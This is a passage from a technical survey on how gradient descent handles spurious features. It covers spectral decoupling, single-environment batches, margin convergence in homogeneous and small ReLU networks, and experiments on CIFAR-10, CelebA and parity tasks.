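Spectral decoupling is older than the other three losses and comes from a different theory. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) argue that when a network learns one feature quickly, it soon classifies most examples well. Those examples then contribute little gradient, so the network fails to learn its other useful features.

They analysed very wide networks, which behave like linear models, using one variable $\alpha_i$ per example for the steepness of the loss there. Let K be the matrix of inner products between the examples' label-multiplied features. With weight decay of strength λ, the variables follow

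$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \eta\left(\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}K\alpha\right),$$

so each example affects the others through K. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs removes K from the equation, and each example then evolves on its own.

Puli and colleagues dispute the gradient starvation explanation for spectral decoupling's success. The theorem on gradient starvation assumes that different examples are nearly perpendicular. In the noisy dataset with B = 10, two pictures with the same label and background have an inner product above 101 about half the time, yet spectral decoupling still reaches 100% accuracy. Puli and colleagues attribute its success to the equal margins instead.

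Their objection applies more to the starvation theorem than to the decoupling step, which does not need perpendicular examples. The decoupling step does need at least as many dimensions as examples, so it cannot explain the run with 1,000 pictures and 300 dimensions. When it applies, every $\alpha_i$ settles at the solution of the same equation, so every example ends with the same margin and the two accounts predict the same classifier.

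The four-point example with B = 1 supports the explanation based on equal margins. Because the points lie at right angles, the two margins already evolve independently under the ordinary loss, but the spurious ratio still shrinks only logarithmically. The penalty helps by giving both margins the same finite target. With the logistic loss, λ = 0.1 in the table's formula and p = 0.9, both margins converge to 1.18, and the ratio reaches 0.01 near t = 50.

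A network can have equal margins and still use the spurious feature. Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label better than their shape did, because a quarter of the labels were wrong. They then tested the networks on digits with the colour correlation reversed. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy and spectral decoupling 68.4%, against 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. But when they removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. The network trained with spectral decoupling was less confident in the colour, and the shape could outweigh it. The researchers tuned the methods on the test setting, which they acknowledge is not possible in general.

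On CelebA, they report that spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% with ordinary training to 83.2%. Puli and colleagues measured a similar 81.4% for spectral decoupling, but ordinary training reached 72.8% when they tuned its learning rate and weight decay. Most of the original gain therefore seems to come from a weak baseline.

### One environment per batch

Training data often come from several sources, such as different hospitals, and the strength of a spurious correlation may vary between them. Stochastic gradient descent normally mixes the sources in each batch. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, Gu and Fang, 2024) proves that in one setting, drawing each batch from a single source can remove the spurious signal without changing the loss.

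The setting is *matrix sensing*, which means recovering an unknown matrix from weighted sums of its entries. The matrix is the sum of an invariant part, which is the same in every environment, and a spurious part whose strength varies. The spurious part does not average to zero, so the best predictor for the pooled data includes it. The model represents its estimate as $UU^\top$, a matrix $U$ times its own transpose. Training starts from a very small $U$ and takes large steps on the squared loss.

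Because the estimate is a product, each component of U grows or shrinks by a factor at each step. While U is small, the invariant component grows by a factor of about 1 + η, where η is the learning rate. A spurious component q follows

$$q_{k+1} \approx (1 + \eta\,\xi_k)\,q_k,$$

where $\xi_k$ is the spurious strength in the environment that supplied batch k. Suppose this factor is 1.9 in half the environments and 0.3 in the other half. Its average is 1.1, and pooled batches would make the component grow by 10% per step. But one step of each kind multiplies the component by 1.9 × 0.3 = 0.57, so batches from single environments usually shrink it. In general, it shrinks roughly when

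$$\eta\,\text{Var}(\xi) > 2\,\mathbb{E}[\xi].$$

The strength of the spurious signal must therefore vary a lot between environments relative to its average, and the steps must be large enough for this variation to matter. Smaller steps make the training path more like that of training on pooled data.

The formal condition is much stronger. Xu and colleagues require the variance of the spurious strength, divided by one plus the absolute value of its mean, to exceed a constant $M_2$, and every strength to stay below $M_1$ in absolute value. The learning rate must lie between $24/M_2$ and $1/(64M_1)$, which is possible only if $M_2$ is more than 1,536 times $M_1$. Since the variance cannot exceed $M_1^2$, the limit $M_1$ on spurious strengths must be more than 1,500 times the strength of the invariant signal. The proof also requires the invariant and spurious parts to be nearly perpendicular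 and training to stop after a limited number of steps.

In their simulations, far less variation was enough. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a spurious strength of either 1 − M or 1 + M, the spurious signal disappeared once M reached about 5. The simple formula for q predicts that the spurious component shrinks only when M is above 6.4, but just below that value it grows so slowly that it probably stays negligible until training ends. Pooled training learned both signals, as a companion theorem predicts. The theorem also shows that the pooled estimate stays far from the invariant matrix throughout training, so stopping earlier would not help.

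The result covers some two-layer networks that square their hidden units, but not the linear classifiers in the four-point example, whose updates add to the weights instead of multiplying them. If those classifiers are trained on batches that alternate between an environment with p = 0.8 and one of equal size with p = 1, small steps follow almost the same path as pooled training at p = 0.9, and the background weight approaches the same ceiling. Xu and colleagues conjecture that the effect requires both varied environments and random batches, but may not require more weights than examples.

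## What happens in neural networks

Unlike a linear classifier, which is given its features, a neural network computes its own in hidden layers. Its output is therefore not linear in its weights, and the theorem of Soudry and colleagues does not cover it in general. Theory for very small networks supports both the preference for large margins and the slow approach to them. The evidence for networks of ordinary size is mostly experimental, and some of it does not fit the theory for linear classifiers.

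### Margins measured in the network's own weights

Most hidden units are *ReLUs* (rectified linear units), which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output zero if the sum is negative. A *leaky* ReLU shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. A network is *homogeneous* if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. That power is 1 for a linear classifier and 2 for a two-layer ReLU network without intercepts. Networks with intercepts in later layers are not homogeneous.

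In 2020 Lyu and Li, and then Ji and Telgarsky, extended the margin result to such networks. In the form that Lyu, Li and colleagues, in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, give it, the theorem applies once the average logistic loss on n examples is below (ln 2)/n, which means that every example is correct. Under gradient flow the loss then goes to zero, the weights θ grow without limit, and their direction converges to a stationary point of

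$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

A stationary point satisfies the same optimality conditions as the max-margin solution of a linear classifier. For a linear classifier, these conditions guarantee the best solution, but the proof relies on margins being linear in the weights. A network's margins are generally nonlinear in its weights, so it can satisfy the conditions at a solution far from the best.

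Even the best solution can differ from the one a linear classifier would reach, because the problem minimises the length of the network's own weights. For example, a network can multiply each feature by the square of a trainable number, so that its output is $u^2 x_{\text{inv}} + v^2 x_{\text{sp}}$. Its squared length, $u^2 + v^2$, is then the sum of the two effective weights, and minimising this sum favours whichever feature is larger. For a majority point (1, B) and an easier minority point (a, −B) with B = 0.5 and a = 3, a linear classifier tends to a spurious ratio of 0.25, while the shortest weights for this network give a ratio of 0. With B = 1.2 and a = 5, the ratio is 1.44 for the linear classifier and 2 for the network.

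The linear theorem applies exactly in one restricted case. Soudry and colleagues show that if only one layer trains, and the ReLUs stop switching on and off for the training examples, the output is linear in that layer's weights. The direction of those weights then converges to a max-margin solution. An example is training only the last layer of a network and freezing the rest. Whether the resulting classifier ignores the background depends on the features from the frozen layers.

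### The four-point example in a two-layer network

Lyu and colleagues proved a stronger result for two-layer leaky ReLU networks without intercepts. The training data must be linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every input x the set also contains −x with the opposite label. If the starting weights are random and small enough, and some technical conditions hold, gradient flow converges to the max-margin linear classifier. For a network with m hidden units, the probability of this is at least $1 - 2^{-(m-1)}$, or 99.8% for ten units.

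The four-point example is symmetric when cows and camels are equally common, because a cow on grass at (1, B) is the mirror image of a camel on sand at (−1, −B). The theorem therefore applies, except when $B^2(2p-1)$ is exactly 1, and the network's limit, like the linear limit, does not depend on the background. The theorem also applies to the training set of (1, 1), (2, −1) and their mirror images. There the network has the same spurious ratio as the linear classifier, one half, so its extra flexibility does not change the geometric skew.

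Early in training, while the weights are tiny, every example has nearly the same loss, and the proof shows that each hidden unit turns toward the average of the label-multiplied inputs or directly away from it. For the four-point example, that average is (1, (2p − 1)B), which is also the direction of the first step in the linear case, so the network starts with the same spurious ratio, $B^2(2p-1)$.

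The theorem gives no rate, but one can calculate it for the simplest case, two hidden units that are mirror images of each other. The output is then linear in the input, with some effective weight vector v. Up to a constant factor in time, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \|v\|\,\big(g + \hat v\,(\hat v \cdot g)\big),$$

where g is the direction of descent for a linear classifier and $\hat v$ is the unit vector along v. Under the exponential loss, the spurious part of the output approaches $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the same ceiling as before. The invariant part grows like ln t + ln ln t instead of ln t. At t = 1,000,000 the extra term is 2.6, compared with 13.8 for the first, so the second layer shortens the delay only a little.

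These results depend on the symmetry. Lyu and colleagues also show that adding three points to any linearly separable dataset can keep gradient flow from reaching the largest margin. In the four-point example, the three points would be a very easy cow at (H, 0) and two barely recognisable cows against very strong backgrounds, at (ε, K) and (ε, −K). With suitable values of H, K and ε, gradient flow from small weights converges to a classifier whose boundary is the original max-margin line, even though no classifier with a straight boundary reaches the largest margin.

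Gradient flow misses the largest margin here, which is an advantage because it stops at the boundary that ignores the background. Without intercepts, that boundary is straight, so the network with the largest margin must use the background, presumably by treating a very strong background of either kind as a sign of a cow. Maximising the margin and finding the invariant classifier can therefore conflict in a network.

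### Two neurons, two training points

A proof that a nonlinear network converges slowly came in March 2026, from Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*. They studied a network with one input and two ReLUs,

$$f(x) = [w_1 x + b_1]_+ - [w_2 x + b_2]_+,$$

where $[z]_+$ is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The training set has one negative example at x = −1 and one positive example at x = 1, so the best boundary is at x = 0. The model contains no spurious feature, and the quantity of interest is the distance between the boundary and zero.

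This distance provably shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, no faster and no slower, for the exponential loss, any fixed learning rate up to 0.5, and almost every starting point with an average loss below 0.5. The slow growth of the weights alone does not prove this, because the intercepts could in principle move the boundary to zero quickly.

They cannot do so because of what each neuron responds to. Once both examples are correct, the neurons specialise until the first is active only on the positive example and the second only on the negative one. From then on, every step changes $w_1$ and $b_1$ by the same amount, so $w_1 - b_1$ never changes again. Likewise every step lowers $w_2$ by as much as it raises $b_2$, so $w_2 + b_2$ stays fixed. Call the two constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the margins of the positive and negative examples. The boundary is at

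$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + m_2 - m_1}{m_1 + m_2 + c_1 - c_2}.$$

The example with the smaller margin has the larger gradient, so the two margins become equal. This is the balancing step of the proof. The numerator then stays at $c_1 + c_2$, while the denominator grows like $2 \ln t$. The boundary can reach zero quickly only if $c_1 + c_2$ is zero.

A common initialisation sets the intercepts to zero and draws the weights at random, so the boundary starts exactly at zero and training then moves it away. Starting from $w_1 = 2.85$ and $w_2 = -0.25$, gradient flow takes the boundary to 0.21 by about t = 30. The boundary is still at 0.15 at t = 1,000 and at 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. For starting weights in a small region around these, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved a lower bound of $1/(25 + 5\ln(1+4t))$ on the boundary's position, valid from t = 7. At t = 1,000 the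 bound is 0.015, a tenth of the true value. Random initialisation lands in that region only about once in 650 tries, but the formula for $x^*$ shows that the pattern is general.

They also ran 10,000 simulations with random starting weights and a learning rate of 0.05. The network learned to classify both points in 2,368 runs, essentially those in which both weights started with the right sign. All 2,368 reached the balanced state, most within a few hundred thousand steps. In about 10% of them, the constant $(c_1 + c_2)/2$ has an absolute value above 1, and bringing the boundary within 0.01 of zero would take a time of around 10⁴³.

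A typical run does much better. The median size of that constant is 0.38, which leaves the boundary about 0.05 from zero at t = 1,000, close enough for many purposes. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to avoid the problem, since the same slow dynamics can arise in part of the network, but their theorem does not cover them.

The delay also has a different cause than in the four-point example. In that example, the data determine the value the background weight tends to, whatever its starting point. Here the data are perfectly balanced, and the delay comes from the lingering effect of the starting weights. Smaller starting weights have a smaller effect, so careful initialisation can remove most of this delay.

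Unequal classes bring back the other kind. Suppose a fraction p of the examples are positive and the starting weights are tiny, with the right signs. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ then nearly vanish, and the two margins follow the same equations as the majority and minority margins in the four-point example with B = 1. The distance of the boundary from zero becomes

$$\frac{m_1 - m_2}{m_1 + m_2},$$

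which is exactly the formula for the spurious ratio. For p = 0.9 it is 0.17 at t = 1,000, and no choice of small starting weights avoids it.

### Data that no straight boundary separates

The logarithm also appears when a linear classifier could not fit the data at all. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, placed positive examples at −1 and 1 and a negative example between them at 0. Their network has two ReLUs with opposite input weights and a shared intercept, plus an output intercept g:

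$$f(x) = [wx + b]_+ + [-wx + b]_+ + g.$$

They proved that, with the logistic loss and a constant learning rate, the learned function approaches

$$f(x) \approx (2|x| - 1)\ln t + (1 - |x|)\ln 3,$$

provided that $|w|$ stays above $|b|$ throughout training. The ideal boundary lies halfway between the classes, at |x| = 1/2. Setting the formula to zero shows that the learned boundary falls short of it by about $\ln 3/(4\ln t)$. The gap is 0.043 at t = 1,000 and 0.021 at t = 1,000,000.

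The middle example's margin lags behind the others by ln 3. This constant comes from the data and the way the two ReLUs share their weights, and it does not depend on the starting weights or the learning rate. In this respect the model resembles the four-point example more than the two-point network does. The delay therefore does not require separable data or an unlucky initialisation.

Nguyen and colleagues also show why large steps are riskier in networks. If a step pushes b below $-|w|$, both ReLUs output zero on all three examples and receive no further gradient. Only the output intercept can still change, and the total loss can never fall below 1.91. This cannot happen with a linear classifier. They prove that if the learning rate grows in proportion to $|w|$ but stays small enough to avoid this failure, the loss falls like 1/(t ln t) instead of 1/t, where t now counts steps. The gain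 is modest, and the direction still converges logarithmically.

### Copying the majority in image networks

None of these small models has a background to rely on. Nagarajan and colleagues tested statistical skew in larger networks by duplicating majority images, which leaves the geometry of the data unchanged.

The handwritten-digit experiment used two versions of each of 30,000 images, one whose added channel agreed with the label and one whose channel disagreed, for a balanced control set of 60,000. A second set included extra copies of the agreeing images, so that they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one, for a total of 330,000. A fully connected ReLU network trained on the second set relied more on the added channel than one trained on the control set, and it lost more accuracy when the channel's strength and its correlation with the label changed.

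A repeat of the test used CIFAR-10 photographs and a 20-layer residual network, an image network whose layers have shortcut connections. The spurious feature was a pattern of coloured lines with ten versions, one for each class. The control set included each of 5,000 photographs once with each version, so the pattern carried no information about the class. The other set added copies of the pictures whose pattern matched their class, until these outnumbered the rest by about nine to one. Again the copies made the network less robust.

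This is good evidence that group size alone matters in real networks, because the two training sets contain the same distinct pictures. If both networks trained for the usual number of epochs, the one trained on copies also took 5.5 times as many steps on the digits and 9.1 times as many on the photographs. In the four-point example, more steps would reduce the reliance, so the extra training probably did not create the effect. But the test measures reliance only at the end of training, so it does not show whether the reliance fades logarithmically.

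A linear classifier that starts from zero weights and trains on the balanced control data would never give the background any weight. Contrary to this linear prediction, the control network on CIFAR-10 was not fully robust to changes in the lines. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect a cause specific to neural networks. A nonlinear network might ignore the lines at their training brightness but still react to lines of other brightnesses, because no training example constrains its output at those brightnesses.

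Their evidence for geometric skew in networks is less direct, because deep networks have no single agreed measure of margin. They instead measured how far the weights move from their initial values, and found that the weights move farther when the network fits more examples. For the residual network, this increase levelled off when the learning rate decayed during training, but reappeared when the rate was fixed.

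In another of their tests, the colour of a picture had nothing to do with its label. They tinted cat and dog pictures blue or green at random, with only about 20 green ones among 18,000. When every test picture was green, a residual network's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training pictures were green. They attribute the drop to a hidden correlation. The difference between the blue and green channels is a copy of the picture, and its sign reverses in green pictures. A classifier can use this copy to fit the blue majority and fit the few green exceptions separately.

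### Four thousand epochs on CIFAR-10

In the best-known long training run, a CIFAR-10 experiment by Soudry and colleagues, validation error fell while validation loss rose. The trend is less clear in the intermediate values.

| Epoch | Length of weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
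| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The error fell by 3.5 percentage points, 3.3 of them by epoch 400, before the network fitted every training picture. The linear theory of slow margin growth applies after a perfect fit, when the error barely changed. Extending training tenfold from epoch 400 lowered the error by another 0.2 points, which is consistent with a logarithmic rate but too small to establish one.

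The growth of the weights fits the linear theory better, since their norm increased very roughly logarithmically. The training loss fell faster than the theory predicts, dropping by a factor of about 3,300 between epochs 50 and 4,000, where a 1/t law would give a factor of 80. The data contained no deliberately added spurious feature, so the run does not measure how a network's reliance on such a feature fades.

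### How an easy feature delays a hard one

In the four-point example, both features are equally simple. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied the difficulty of the features and tracked both through training. Their inputs were strings of +1s and −1s. One group of positions determined the label through the core feature, their term for the invariant feature. A separate group carried a simpler spurious feature, which agreed with the label with probability p, and the remaining positions were noise.

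The experiments used two families of features. A *parity* is the product of all the positions in its group, so flipping any one of them reverses it. A *staircase* adds up products of increasing length, $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$, and takes the sign. Staircases are much easier to learn, because each short product helps the network find the next. The main experiments trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on 10,000 new examples each epoch, so the network could not memorise a training set.

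Qiu and colleagues measured how many epochs the network needed to reach a correlation of 0.95 (97.5% accuracy) with the core feature on data without the spurious correlation. Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature more, but even one almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference until p reached about 0.8, after which the number of epochs rose steeply.

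Part of their explanation closely parallels the linear case. For parities, they calculated how strongly the first gradient favours each feature's positions over the noise. If the inputs have n positions and the spurious and core features use s and c of them, the advantage of the spurious feature over the core feature is, up to constants,

$$(2p-1)\,n^{(c-s)/2}.$$

In the linear example, the corresponding ratio is $(2p-1)B^2$. Simplicity therefore has much the same effect in the network as size has in a linear classifier, and this effect grows exponentially with the gap in complexity.

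The delay comes next. Suppose part of the network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible, so that its output is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ in favour of the label the feature suggests. The logistic loss then has slope 1 − p on majority examples and p on minority ones, instead of 1/2 on both. Weighting each slope by the size of its group gives p(1 − p) for either group, where balanced data would give 1/4. The gradient that teaches the core feature is therefore smaller by a factor of

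$$4p(1-p).$$

This factor is 0.96 at p = 0.6, 0.64 at p = 0.8, 0.36 at p = 0.9 and 0.04 at p = 0.99. If learning time varied inversely with it, the core feature would take 4% longer to learn at p = 0.6, 56% longer at p = 0.8 and 25 times as long at p = 0.99. This smooth curve could look like the threshold in their measurements. Qiu and colleagues suggest two other contributing causes: the spurious feature's gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain correlation, and a strongly correlated feature is harder to unlearn.

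With p = 0.9, the network's reliance on the spurious feature first rose and then fell as the core feature caught up. The spurious feature itself remained. Separate groups of hidden units carried the two features, and the units for the spurious one kept their weights even after long training. Once the network has learned both features, with outputs of size $\gamma_c$ for the core feature and $\gamma_s$ for the spurious one, the average loss is

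$$p\,\ell_{\log}(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) + (1-p)\,\ell_{\log}(\gamma_c - \gamma_s),$$

up to the choice of units. This is the loss of the four-point example, with whole subnetworks in place of single weights. Qiu and colleagues write that the best $\gamma_s$ goes to zero as $\gamma_c$ grows without limit. In fact it goes to the usual ceiling, $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and only its share of the output goes to zero. The correction strengthens their conclusion that the spurious feature persists.

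The formula does not explain all the experimental results. It implies that the best spurious output falls by half as the core feature becomes dominant, whatever the value of p. In the experiments, the spurious units kept nearly all their weight when p was high but lost much of it when p was around 0.6. Changes in the hidden units themselves must matter, and the linear account does not include them.

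When the network trained on a fixed set of only 20,000 parity examples, many runs never recovered and ended with a low core correlation, presumably because the network could memorise the exceptions before it found the core feature. But in the four-point example, a finite training set only delays the invariant classifier, as long as the set includes both groups.

Because the hidden layers contain the useful feature, retraining only the last layer on balanced data improved robustness, with the largest gains early in training. Qiu and colleagues traced these gains mainly to smaller last-layer weights on the spurious units. On the staircase task, however, the network learned both features at the same time, so its early mistakes were a poor way to identify minority examples. On that task, Just Train Twice and similar methods inferred groups whose overlap score with the true minority was below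 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

By contrast, image networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs were largely insensitive to both the difficulty of the spurious feature and the strength of its correlation, in tests that paired photographs with simpler images as the spurious feature. These networks represent the core feature well from the outset, so they have little time to learn the spurious one first. Pretraining does not fully protect a network, since those that Puli and colleagues fine-tuned were also pretrained and still did poorly on the worst groups.
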